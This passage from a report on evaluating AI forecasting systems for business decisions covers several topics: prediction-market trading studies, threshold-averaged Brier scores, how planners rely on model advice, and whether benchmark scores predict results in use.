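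Astra bought a few cheap forecasts and made slightly better decisions than any fixed policy. But Nagashima didn't test Astra without the forecasts, so we can't tell how much they helped. On 16 cases, telling Astra to account for the price of forecasts cut its spending by 98.5% and raised its decision loss by only 1.6%, so most of the forecasts it had been buying did little to improve its decisions.

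Nagashima, the sole author, works for a company called Neurogica. The cases cover only 16 dates. Weighting loss and forecast spending equally is arbitrary, although Astra also came first with two other weightings. The study compares the decisions but doesn't report how accurate the forecasts were, so a buyer can't use it to work out how much a given gain in accuracy would save.

### Prediction Arena

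Trading on a prediction market turns forecasts into decisions with real money at stake. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions, and could search the web, keep notes and trade. The researchers chose 29 series of markets and let each model put at most 15% of its account in any one market. From February 9, the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could pick any market.

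The win rates below cover only bets that the models held until the outcome.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi win rate | Polymarket return | Polymarket win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% | 14.3% |
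| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0% | no trades |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate initial predictions were the main cause of success. On Kalshi, the rank correlation between return and win rate is 0.66, but a correlation that high could easily arise by chance with only six models. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate but the second-worst return, while GLM-4.7 had the lowest win rate and almost broke even.

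A win rate is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it depends on the prices a trader pays. Someone who buys contracts at 95 cents and wins 90% of the time loses money, while someone who buys at 10 cents and wins 15% of the time makes a 50% profit. The researchers did not compare the models' probabilities with outcomes, and they list calibration as future work. The study therefore can't show how closely returns follow forecasting accuracy as measured by a Brier score.

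The Kalshi results mostly concern weather, which made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled bets. They also depend heavily on when the test ended. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6. Five days later it lost 9% in a single session, when several related bets lost at the same time, and it finished down 20%.

The paper emphasizes the difference between the platforms, reporting average losses of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure looks too high, because the models lost an average of 24.0% over the whole 57 days, and 13.8 points of that loss had occurred by February 14. Some models also made few trades on Polymarket, which limited their possible losses.

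### What trading profit measures

Profit measures a model's edge over the crowd, and a model that copies the market price has no edge. Such an edge is hard to find. Yang and colleagues calculated what each model in Prophet Arena would have earned by betting $1 on every market. GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market (0.184 against 0.187, well within the margin of error), but it would have got back only 94 cents for each dollar bet.

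Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show exactly how accuracy and profit are related. (One of them works for Kalshi.) Let p be the forecast, q the market price and o the outcome, 1 or 0. A trader who buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells them if the number is negative, makes a profit of

2(p − q)(o − q) = [(q − o)² − (p − o)²] + (p − q)²

before fees and any effect of the trade on the price. The part in square brackets is the forecaster's improvement on the market's Brier score. The last term is the squared distance between forecast and price, which is never negative. This way of betting therefore turns any advantage in accuracy into profit, but it can also make money without one.

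For example, suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the true probability is 60%, and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. The trader buys 0.8 contracts, each worth 10 cents more than its price on average, and so gains 8 cents on average. The trade is profitable because the forecast and the true probability are both above the price. But a company that used the 90% forecast to decide whether to take an expensive precaution could make a bad mistake.

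The size of the bets can matter as much as the forecasts. Gu and colleagues simulated trades on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. Trading on Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts returned 39% with the rule above and about 9% when the trader bet on the forecasts that differed most from the market. It lost all the money when bets were sized with the Kelly criterion, a standard formula that treats the forecast as the true probability. With one of the prompts tested, GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market by Brier score, but trading on its forecasts still returned 17%. These simulations assume that trades never move the price.

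In Prediction Arena, models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome, so their returns depended partly on how prices moved in the meantime. Returns also depend on fees. In a live test by Gu and colleagues, Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days and paid $26 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The researchers present the test only as a check that their method can work in a real market.

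Separating skill from luck takes many bets. *Foresight Arena* estimates that a good forecaster can improve on a busy, well-calibrated market's Brier score by only 0.01 to 0.03. Someone who knows the true probability gains 0.01 when the price is off by 10 points. A trader with that advantage who buys at 50 cents has a 60% chance of winning, and needs about 100 independent bets for the average profit to reach twice its standard error. With a 53% chance, the trader needs about 1,100.

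Buyers should treat the trading gains of start-ups such as FutureSearch and Preseen as self-reported unless someone outside the firm has checked them. A firm that wants its record to count as evidence should disclose every account it has opened, its forecasts and the market prices at the time, the size of each bet, and its returns after fees. It should also report what bets of equal size would have earned. Even a verified profit is evidence only about events that have a market, and the port strikes that worry the freight company may not have one.

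### The case for averaging over thresholds

A benchmark's operators don't know who will use a model or how much its mistakes will harm them. If they picked one probability threshold for acting on a forecast, the ranking would suit users whose thresholds are near it and mislead everyone else. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that the Brier score avoids this choice by averaging over all thresholds.

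Imagine users whose thresholds θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each with a possible loss of 1, so that protection costs θ. They all receive the forecast x. If the event doesn't happen, users with thresholds below x have wasted θ each. If it does happen, users with thresholds above x lose 1 when they could have paid θ, so their mistake costs 1 − θ. Doubling the average cost of these mistakes gives

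- no event: 2∫₀ˣ θ dθ = x²
- event: 2∫ₓ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − x)²

Each of these is the Brier score for that outcome. The logarithmic score is a similar average, but it gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains. It therefore suits users whose potential losses are very large relative to the cost of protection.

In the delivery example, B is cheaper at thresholds below 16%, A is cheaper between 20% and 80%, and they cost the same at other thresholds. If users were spread evenly over all thresholds, using A instead of B would save them an average of $209 per 100 deliveries. A's better Brier score therefore correctly indicates that A is the cheaper choice for those users on average, but a company with a 10% threshold would spend less with B.

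Real thresholds are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Medical statisticians have objected that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no doctor would use. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) respond by averaging the score only over a plausible range of thresholds. They tested this on breast cancer predictions, for which recommended thresholds for preventive treatment run from 1.66% to 3%. One model had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three), but its score over that range was about 18% better than theirs.

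### Scoring a system at the user's thresholds

The freight company can do the same for its own decisions. Suppose a backup truck costs between $8 and $12 and a failed delivery between $80 and $160. The threshold is between 5% (8/160) and 15% (12/80). To score a forecaster over this range, the company counts every forecast above 15% as 15% and every forecast below 5% as 5%, then calculates the Brier score. It subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment.

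| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score after limiting forecasts to 5–15% | 0.2231 | 0.2205 |
| Same score for perfect forecasts | 0.2113 | 0.2113 |
| Difference | 0.0118 | 0.0092 |
| Average avoidable cost per delivery, for a $100 loss | $5.90 | $4.60 |

The last row is the difference divided by twice the width of the range (0.2) and multiplied by $100. Flores and colleagues' formula leaves out the factor of two, which changes the amounts but not the ranking.

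This score doesn't depend on differences that can't affect the decision, such as 40% versus 90%. The company should still keep the original probabilities, because its costs may change, and that difference would affect the decision if the threshold became 50%.

The company should also calculate what following the forecasts would have cost on past deliveries, including the price of the forecasts. It can compare the total with the cost of always booking, never booking, and its present practice. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend using these systems only where they are measurably better than simpler alternatives at an acceptable cost. The calculation assumes that staff follow the rule, which they may not. It also works only if the precaution didn't change the outcome. A backup truck doesn't affect whether the usual delivery fails, but if the company offers a bonus to prevent a strike and no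 strike follows, it can't tell whether the forecast was right.

When a decision has more than two options, the company can use the forecast to calculate each option's expected cost and choose the cheapest. Raeth and Ludwig suggest comparing the expected costs of the chosen options with the actual costs. If the expected costs were $900 a month and the company paid $1,400, the probabilities may be wrong in the range that matters for its decisions.

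If a system's probabilities are poorly calibrated, a different cutoff may work better, such as acting when the forecast reaches 20% instead of 10%. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts, tries every possible cutoff and reports the highest economic value. A company that searches for a cutoff this way should choose it using older cases and test it on newer ones.

A hundred decisions may not be enough to choose a supplier. In the delivery example, the whole difference between A and B comes from the 25 deliveries with a 16% failure rate. There is about a 21% chance that two or fewer of them fail instead of the expected four, which would make A cheaper. The company would learn more from additional cases with risks near its threshold than from additional cases that are obviously safe or dangerous.

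## Measuring how people rely on the forecasts

At the freight company, a planner with years of experience with port strikes may weigh the model's forecast against her own view before reaching a conclusion. A benchmark scores only the model's forecast, so it can't show how accurate her conclusion will be. That also depends on how accurate she was to begin with, whether she and the model tend to make the same mistakes, and how well she can tell which forecasts to follow.

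### Over-reliance, under-reliance and weight on advice

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a language model more than its abilities justify, for example by accepting a wrong answer. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, such as rejecting a correct answer. Both terms describe behaviour rather than trust, which is an attitude. Someone with little trust in a model may still follow it to save time.

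These definitions suit questions that already have a right answer. A single forecast is harder to classify, because a 30% chance of a strike may have been excellent advice even if the dockers then walk out. Researchers can instead measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the planner puts the chance of a strike at 20%, the model says 60%, and she settles on 30%. Her weight on the advice is (30 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means that she copied it. If the strike happens, her Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.49, but copying the model would have given her 0.16.

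One case can't show whether 0.25 was too low. The best weight depends on both forecasters' usual errors and how closely those errors are related. For numerical estimates that are not systematically too high or too low, it is

w = (h² − rhm) ÷ (h² + m² − 2rhm)

where h and m are the standard deviations of the human's and the model's errors, and r is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the planner's forecasts of how long strikes last have a standard deviation of 20 days and the model's have 10. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 400/500 = 0.8, and the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 8.9 days, slightly better than the model's. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 1, so the planner can't improve on the model by averaging her view with it. She can only help by recognising particular cases where the model is wrong.

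### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

People may check a model less as it improves. Suppose the company makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an old model and 100 with a new one, and staff accept all the correct advice.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong advice | 20 | 10 |
| Errors that staff catch | 12 | 1 |
| Right final decisions | 92 | 91 |

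The new model makes half as many errors, but the final decisions are slightly worse. Staff would have to catch at least two of its ten errors to do as well as before. If they also rejected some of the right advice, that would reduce the number of correct decisions.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found that doctors' reliance on an AI varied with their trust in it. For each of 30 simulated patients, doctors chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's choice and stated confidence, and then chose again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. In cases where they had first disagreed with the AI, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. In the same kind of case, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. The researchers did not assign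 trust at random, so doctors who trusted the AI more may also have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

### The standard experiment

To measure reliance, researchers ask people for a first estimate, show advice to a randomly chosen group, and then ask everyone for a final estimate. They need the first estimate to calculate the weight on advice. They also need the group without advice for comparison, because people may improve just by thinking again, and both groups should have the same amount of time and background information.

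In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a city manager who forecasts things like the number of applications for a grant, as part of a university course. They received advice that the researchers had written beforehand and described as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant, or a human expert. Average error fell by 34% to 41% between first and final forecasts in the three parts of the game, but the study had no separate control group, so some of that improvement might have happened without advice.

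The method of calculation affected which adviser seemed most influential. Fitting one weight to all the forecasts gave 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for the other two advisers. Averaging the separate weights gave 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The first method depends more on cases where the advice was far from the person's initial forecast. The second is unstable when the advice is close to that forecast. For example, someone who starts at 50%, hears 52% and ends at 55% has a weight of 2.5. The researchers therefore left out cases with a gap below five units and limited each weight to between 0 and 1. Neither ranking is reliable, but a company comparing two suppliers should use the same method for both.

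In ten rounds, the personal AI's forecast was optional, and participants had to type a code within a time limit to see it. Twenty of the 69 never saw it, and only three saw it every time. When the code had ten characters and the limit was eight seconds, 31 of 58 attempts failed. A supplier that assumes every user has read its forecasts would mistake a user's failure to see them for distrust.

The last part of the game shows why the best adviser for a group of users may look inaccurate on its own. Suppose the right answer is 500 and the personal AI says 440. The researchers would then have the city's AI say 560, so that the two answers averaged 500. A benchmark would record an error of 60 for the city's AI. Participants' average error was 5.5 units lower with this distorted advice, although the difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher). A real adviser couldn't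 use this method, because choosing the distortion requires knowing the right answer.

### The 2024 experiment with forecasting assistants

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how chatbots affect people's forecasts of real events. They recruited participants online in November 2023 and analysed forecasts from 991 of them. Participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea and the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. Each person had one of three chatbots and had to use it at least once. Two of the chatbots were GPT-4 Turbo, one instructed to forecast like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The third, given to the control group, was an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

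Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant (p = 0.39). One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result. Many participants' forecasts were far too low, possibly because they confused the figure with the price of bitcoin, and the overconfident assistant's high forecasts happened to help. Without that question, error was 41% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 29% lower with the overconfident one. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

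People gained from the overconfident assistant even though it was a bad forecaster. When the researchers asked both assistants for direct forecasts, the superforecasting one was closer on all six questions. Its forecast for arrivals by sea was 20% too high, while the overconfident assistant's was 471% too high. A benchmark would have ranked the two correctly, yet people with the better assistant had lower average errors on only three of the six questions. On the number of commercial flights, the better assistant was off by 4% and the other by 46%, but people with the worse assistant did better.

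Xu and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show why accuracy rose. Discussing a question with a capable model may help even if the model's forecast is wrong. People who know nothing about a quantity may also benefit from any figure of roughly the right size. A planner who already knows how often dockers strike would gain less from such a figure. The experiment also doesn't show that an assistant is better than no AI, since everyone had a chatbot.

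### Whether people still add anything

In 2024, the main question was whether a model could help a person forecast. Now that the best systems forecast about as well as skilled people, a company also needs to know whether a person improves the model's forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues expected this change and compared it to chess, where they say people could usefully assist computers only from 1994 to 2004.

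*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in which people and models predicted how new ventures would do. Combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the people could not question or correct the model.

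This is consistent with *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), which notes that studies typically don't find that people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 members did better than groups of only people or only models. The people were less accurate on average, but their answers varied more. The formula above can explain both results, because a weaker forecaster improves an average only if its errors differ enough from the stronger one's.

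People's role in forecasting is also changing. *Programming Prescience* (2026) studied people who build forecasting bots and suggests that building and evaluating them may become a significant human task. In his newsletter *Telling the Future* (2026), de Neufville writes that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. If so, a planner can't repeat the research behind every forecast and has to choose what to check.

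### Explanations and stated uncertainty

A written explanation might help the planner choose, but it can also make a bad forecast more convincing. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. A statistical model recommended an answer and was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. One group saw only the recommendation. Two others also saw GPT-4's analysis of factors such as education or criminal record, which one group saw one factor at a time and the other saw all at once. Neither version made people significantly more accurate.

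GPT-4 had no information about how the statistical model had reached its answer. The researchers had asked it to explain how each factor supported the recommendation, so its explanations also supported recommendations that were wrong. In a second experiment, an algorithm trained on earlier participants' reactions chose which pieces of analysis to show. People saw fewer pieces, made significantly more accurate decisions, and over-relied less on the model.

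Srinivasan and Thomason also matched the AI's explanations to the user's trust. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%, but these are the best results from small groups, each with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Adapting the explanations also requires users to keep reporting their trust, since the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour.

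Neither of these studies tested live forecasting. The participants judged incomes, reoffending, medical cases and school science questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The doctors learned after each case whether the AI had been right, but the freight company's planner may wait six months to find out, so her trust could stay too high or too low for much longer.

Giving people ways to check an AI's answers may not be enough either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, but over-reliance and under-reliance both persisted. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes to chatbots, and some checked everything while others checked nothing. Participants also agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot's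 style was warm rather than neutral. A supplier could therefore change how much people rely on a system by changing its tone, without changing its benchmark score.

Stated uncertainty can help people decide when to follow a model, but only if it is accurate. Suppose the planner is 75% sure that a strike will happen, and the model says it won't, with 85% confidence. If both are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is right is

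(0.85 × 0.25) ÷ (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) = 65%

so she should believe the model. But if the model is right only 70% of the time when it claims 85%, the same calculation gives 44%, and she should keep her own view.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested the effect of showing people a model's confidence. People answered reasoning questions, and then some saw only a model's answer while others also saw the probability it gave of being right. The freight company could run a similar test by showing half its planners "60%" and the other half "60%, with five runs ranging from 45% to 75%". It should compare the accuracy of the two groups' final forecasts as well as how much weight they gave the advice, because giving it less weight is an improvement only if planners discount the bad forecasts more than the good ones.

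### When many people follow the same model

A company that asks several planners for forecasts expects some of their errors to cancel. If 11 planners are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If they all start copying a model that is right 80% of the time, each planner becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80% because they all make the same errors.

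Something like this may have happened in the 2024 experiment. Without the bitcoin question, people with the overconfident assistant had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.67 for the control group. But on the paper's measure of crowd accuracy, their error was 0.28 and the control group's was 0.15. The paper doesn't make clear whether this measure is the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors, and only the first measures how well a crowd would do. With the bitcoin question included, the result reversed, so the evidence is weak.

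Using several models may not restore the lost variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster.

That figure is high partly because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0% and 100% would have an error correlation of 0.75 on questions where Yes and No are equally common. All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault. A company that uses several models should check whether they tend to err in the same direction on its own questions.

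Shared errors could also affect what buyers use to judge a model, such as market prices. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' forecasts extrapolate too much from past trends in individual shares, whose returns actually tend to reverse. If many traders followed such forecasts, they could push prices in the direction of the models' error. A buyer who then saw that a model agreed with the market might take this as independent evidence that the model was reliable.

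Spiro looked for a similar effect on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would later say, but the effect was not significant after allowing for movement towards the true outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when few people can have been using language models to forecast.

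According to Telling the Future, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Their scores may therefore not show what people can do without AI, so a buyer who uses a human panel as a reference should ask which AI tools its members used. The same applies to any new superforecaster round on ForecastBench.

### What to log

For each forecast, the freight company should record the planner's initial estimate, the model's advice exactly as she saw it, her final estimate and decision, and the outcome. The software should hide the model's forecast until she has entered her initial estimate. It should also record whether she opened the advice, which version of the model produced it, and whether she consulted another AI.

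Staff in a hurry may type any number as their first estimate to get to the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri discouraged this by basing a quarter of each round's score on the first forecast. The company could also score first estimates, or ask for them in only a random fifth of cases so that people have time to take them seriously.

Once enough outcomes are known, the company can compare three average Brier scores. Suppose the planners' first estimates score 0.20, the model's forecasts 0.15, and the planners' final estimates 0.17. The planners became more accurate, but they would have done better by copying the model's forecasts. If their final estimates scored 0.13, they would be adding something the model's forecasts lack. The company should also look at each planner separately, because an average weight of 0.5 can mean that every planner moves halfway to the model's forecast, or that half of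 them copy it and the other half ignore it.

The company can't tell from the log how the planners would have decided if it had never bought the model. Finding that out would take a trial with a control group. The planners' first estimates may also change over time. If they move closer to the model's forecasts, the company should check whether the planners' Brier scores have improved. If not, the planners may just be learning to guess the model's forecasts, in which case the company is losing the independent view it needs to catch the model's errors.

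## Testing whether benchmark scores predict results in use

The freight company can use its log to judge how well one system works with its planners, but not whether a ForecastBench score was a good reason to choose that system. To find that out, someone would have to use many models with known scores for real work and check whether the higher-scoring ones gave better results, which would directly test the benchmark's criterion validity.

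Nobody seems to have published a comparison of models' forecasting scores with their measured reliability in use. Four searches in October 2026, three of preprints and one of the wider web, found none. A bank or a supplier may have made one and kept it private. In their August survey, Xu and colleagues describe a model trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from the news. Its developers tested it on a live benchmark, but it has not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

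Perrett and colleagues cite a study in which 95% of companies' pilot projects with language models brought no return on investment, and they contrast this with the models' high benchmark scores. But this overall figure doesn't show whether pilots with higher-scoring models did better than the rest.

### Correlations with other tests

The published correlations mostly compare one test with another. In the first round of ForecastBench, in 2024, Karger and colleagues compared models' Brier scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers, and found a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.003). Lower Brier scores are better, so models that people preferred also tended to forecast better. The correlation between Brier scores and the computing power used in training was −0.67 (p = 0.046), which is consistent with a sample of only about nine models. The researchers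 extended this trend to estimate how much computing power a model would need to match the superforecasters, and the top of the 95% interval was almost 900 times the bottom.

Li and colleagues say that scores in their strategy game track real-world forecasting, but they checked this against other benchmarks, which don't measure what happens when someone uses the forecasts. Lee and colleagues also compared their game only with other tests. More capable models did worse on some of the extreme outcomes that Merrill and colleagues tested, so general ability isn't a safe substitute for a forecasting test either.

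Tests can correlate simply because newer models are better at most things. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, none of them about forecasting, using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many tests. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor (R² = 0.505).

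An R² of 0.505 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. If forecasting scores and results in use each had that correlation with release date, they would have a correlation of about 0.5 with each other even if nothing else connected them. The standard formula for removing the effect of a third quantity, here the release date d, is

r(x, y without d) = (r(x, y) − r(x, d) × r(y, d)) ÷ √((1 − r(x, d)²)(1 − r(y, d)²))

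With these figures, an observed correlation of 0.6 between scores and results would shrink to 0.19 among models of the same age. Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window because a buyer choosing between current models needs the same-age correlation.

Zhu also asked whether four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Three factors together predicted scores on a held-out work benchmark slightly better than a simple average of the other benchmarks did (81% of the variation, compared with 77%), but the simple average did better with a different family of prediction methods. A forecasting benchmark might similarly add a little to a general index, but Zhu acknowledges that such tests do not establish how models perform on real professional tasks.

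*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) treats model size similarly, separating it from a model's capabilities and from the measurement error in each score. The resulting estimates predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an earlier method did, but these were still benchmark scores rather than results in use.

A benchmark ranking may not hold even on similar tasks. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) discuss a competition in which 149 teams' AI agents worked on industrial maintenance. For planning, the rank correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation was 0.69 across 20 teams. For execution, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues conclude that aggregate scores don't predict what an operator would see in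 deployment. But the hidden evaluation was also a test, not deployment, and the interval for execution is wide enough that the public ranking could still be moderately useful.

A benchmark that predicts results in use may not continue to do so. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, points out that coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores less predictive of how they do on other tasks. Fodor expects this problem to be worse for language models, because developers can adapt them to a test much more thoroughly. As developers tune their systems to ForecastBench's published question forms, researchers would therefore need to recheck any evidence that its scores predict results in use.

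### A medical study to copy

The closest thing to the missing study comes from medicine. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether MedQA, a benchmark built from American medical licensing questions, predicts accuracy on real patients' records. For each question, they found ten records in which a doctor's assessment and plan mentioned the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the records.

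| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on records | Accuracy on records matched to questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The paper calls the correlation between exam and real-world accuracy modest, but the first two columns of figures give a correlation of −0.06, which is practically zero. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.73, so a strong correlation in either direction is still possible.

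The last column compares performance question by question. When a model answered an exam question correctly, it was about nine percentage points more accurate on average on the matching records than on all records. Alaa and colleagues consider this a small improvement. The difference suggests that the exam measures something relevant, even though its scores did not rank these seven models correctly.

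The study has other weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real records, which lowered its accuracy for a reason that may have little to do with medical knowledge. Only the exam was multiple-choice. Cases that share a diagnosis can also differ in what makes them hard. The researchers used old records, so no doctor acted on the models' answers.

A forecasting version would match benchmark questions with real questions that organisations had asked on the same subject and over the same time horizon. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run the comparison themselves and publish only the results, so that patient records never leave the hospital. Companies could do the same to keep their questions confidential.

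### Comparing many models

A direct test of criterion validity would have five steps.

1. Choose at least 20 models, from weak to strong, released within a few months of each other.
2. Write down each model's benchmark score before the study starts.
3. Give every model the same real questions, with the same instructions and sources.
4. After the outcomes arrive, calculate the result that matters to users, such as the avoidable cost of following each model's forecasts.
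5. Calculate the correlation between scores and results across the models.

The number of models in the first step depends on the true correlation, ρ. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation (80% power), the study needs

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ artanh ρ)²

where artanh ρ is ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If ρ is 0.6, artanh ρ is 0.693 and n is 3 + 16.3, so the study needs 20 models. If ρ is 0.3, it needs 85.

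Twenty models are enough to detect a correlation of 0.6 but not to measure it precisely. An observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.82. This calculation also assumes that the models are independent, and five versions of one model provide less information than five independent models. Asking more questions makes each model's result less noisy but can't make up for having few models.

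Noise matters because it weakens the observed correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of result)

Here reliability is the share of the variation between models that isn't due to chance. Suppose it is 0.8 for the benchmark and 0.5 for the results in use, which may rest on fewer questions. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.38, and the study would need 53 models instead of 20.

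These five steps test what would have happened if people had followed the forecasts exactly. To account for how people actually respond, researchers would have to assign models at random to different teams or decisions, because a company can't make the same decision 20 times. That would be much more expensive, and differences between the teams would add noise.

### Why a score may screen models but not rank them

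Buyers usually use a leaderboard to discard the weak models, then compare the few at the top, whose scores are close together. This narrow range makes it harder to tell whether higher scores predict better results in use. Universities have the same difficulty when they check entrance marks against later grades, because they only see the grades of applicants they admitted.

Narrowing the range weakens the correlation. If the standard deviation of the shortlisted models' scores is a fraction u of the full standard deviation, the correlation becomes

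r = ρu ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For ρ = 0.6 and u = 0.3, r is 0.18/√(0.64 + 0.0324), or 0.22. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that results vary around the line equally for strong and weak models. The third column below also assumes bell-shaped distributions.

| Spread of scores, compared with all models | Correlation with results | Chance that the higher-scoring of two models gives better results | Models needed for 80% power |
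|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 70% | 20 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 61% | 62 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 57% | 161 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 52% | about 1,400 |

The benchmark is equally good in every row. A buyer could reasonably use it to rule out the bottom half of the candidates and still do little better than chance when choosing between the top two. Coarse scores make that choice harder. In the maintenance competition, 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, according to Patel and colleagues, so many teams were tied.

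A study of only leading models could underestimate how well a benchmark predicts results in use. Researchers who found a correlation of 0.22 among those models might conclude that the benchmark was nearly useless, even if the correlation across all models was 0.6. Researchers should therefore report the spread of scores along with the correlation, and include some weak models even if buyers wouldn't consider them.

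### Running candidates silently

The freight company can find out whether a particular candidate is better than its current method without knowing whether benchmarks work in general. It can run a silent trial, in which the candidate forecasts real questions but nobody making decisions sees the answers.

The company first fixes the questions, the criteria for settling them, the candidate's version and the time of each forecast. The time matters because some models in *TimeSeek* could beat the market early in a question's life but not later. A candidate forecasting on Friday would also have an unfair advantage over a planner who forecast on Monday. The company then records both forecasts for every question and waits for the outcomes.

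For each question, it subtracts the candidate's Brier score from the score of the existing process. A positive average means that the candidate did better. The number of independent questions needed to detect an average difference of δ with 80% power is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ δ)²

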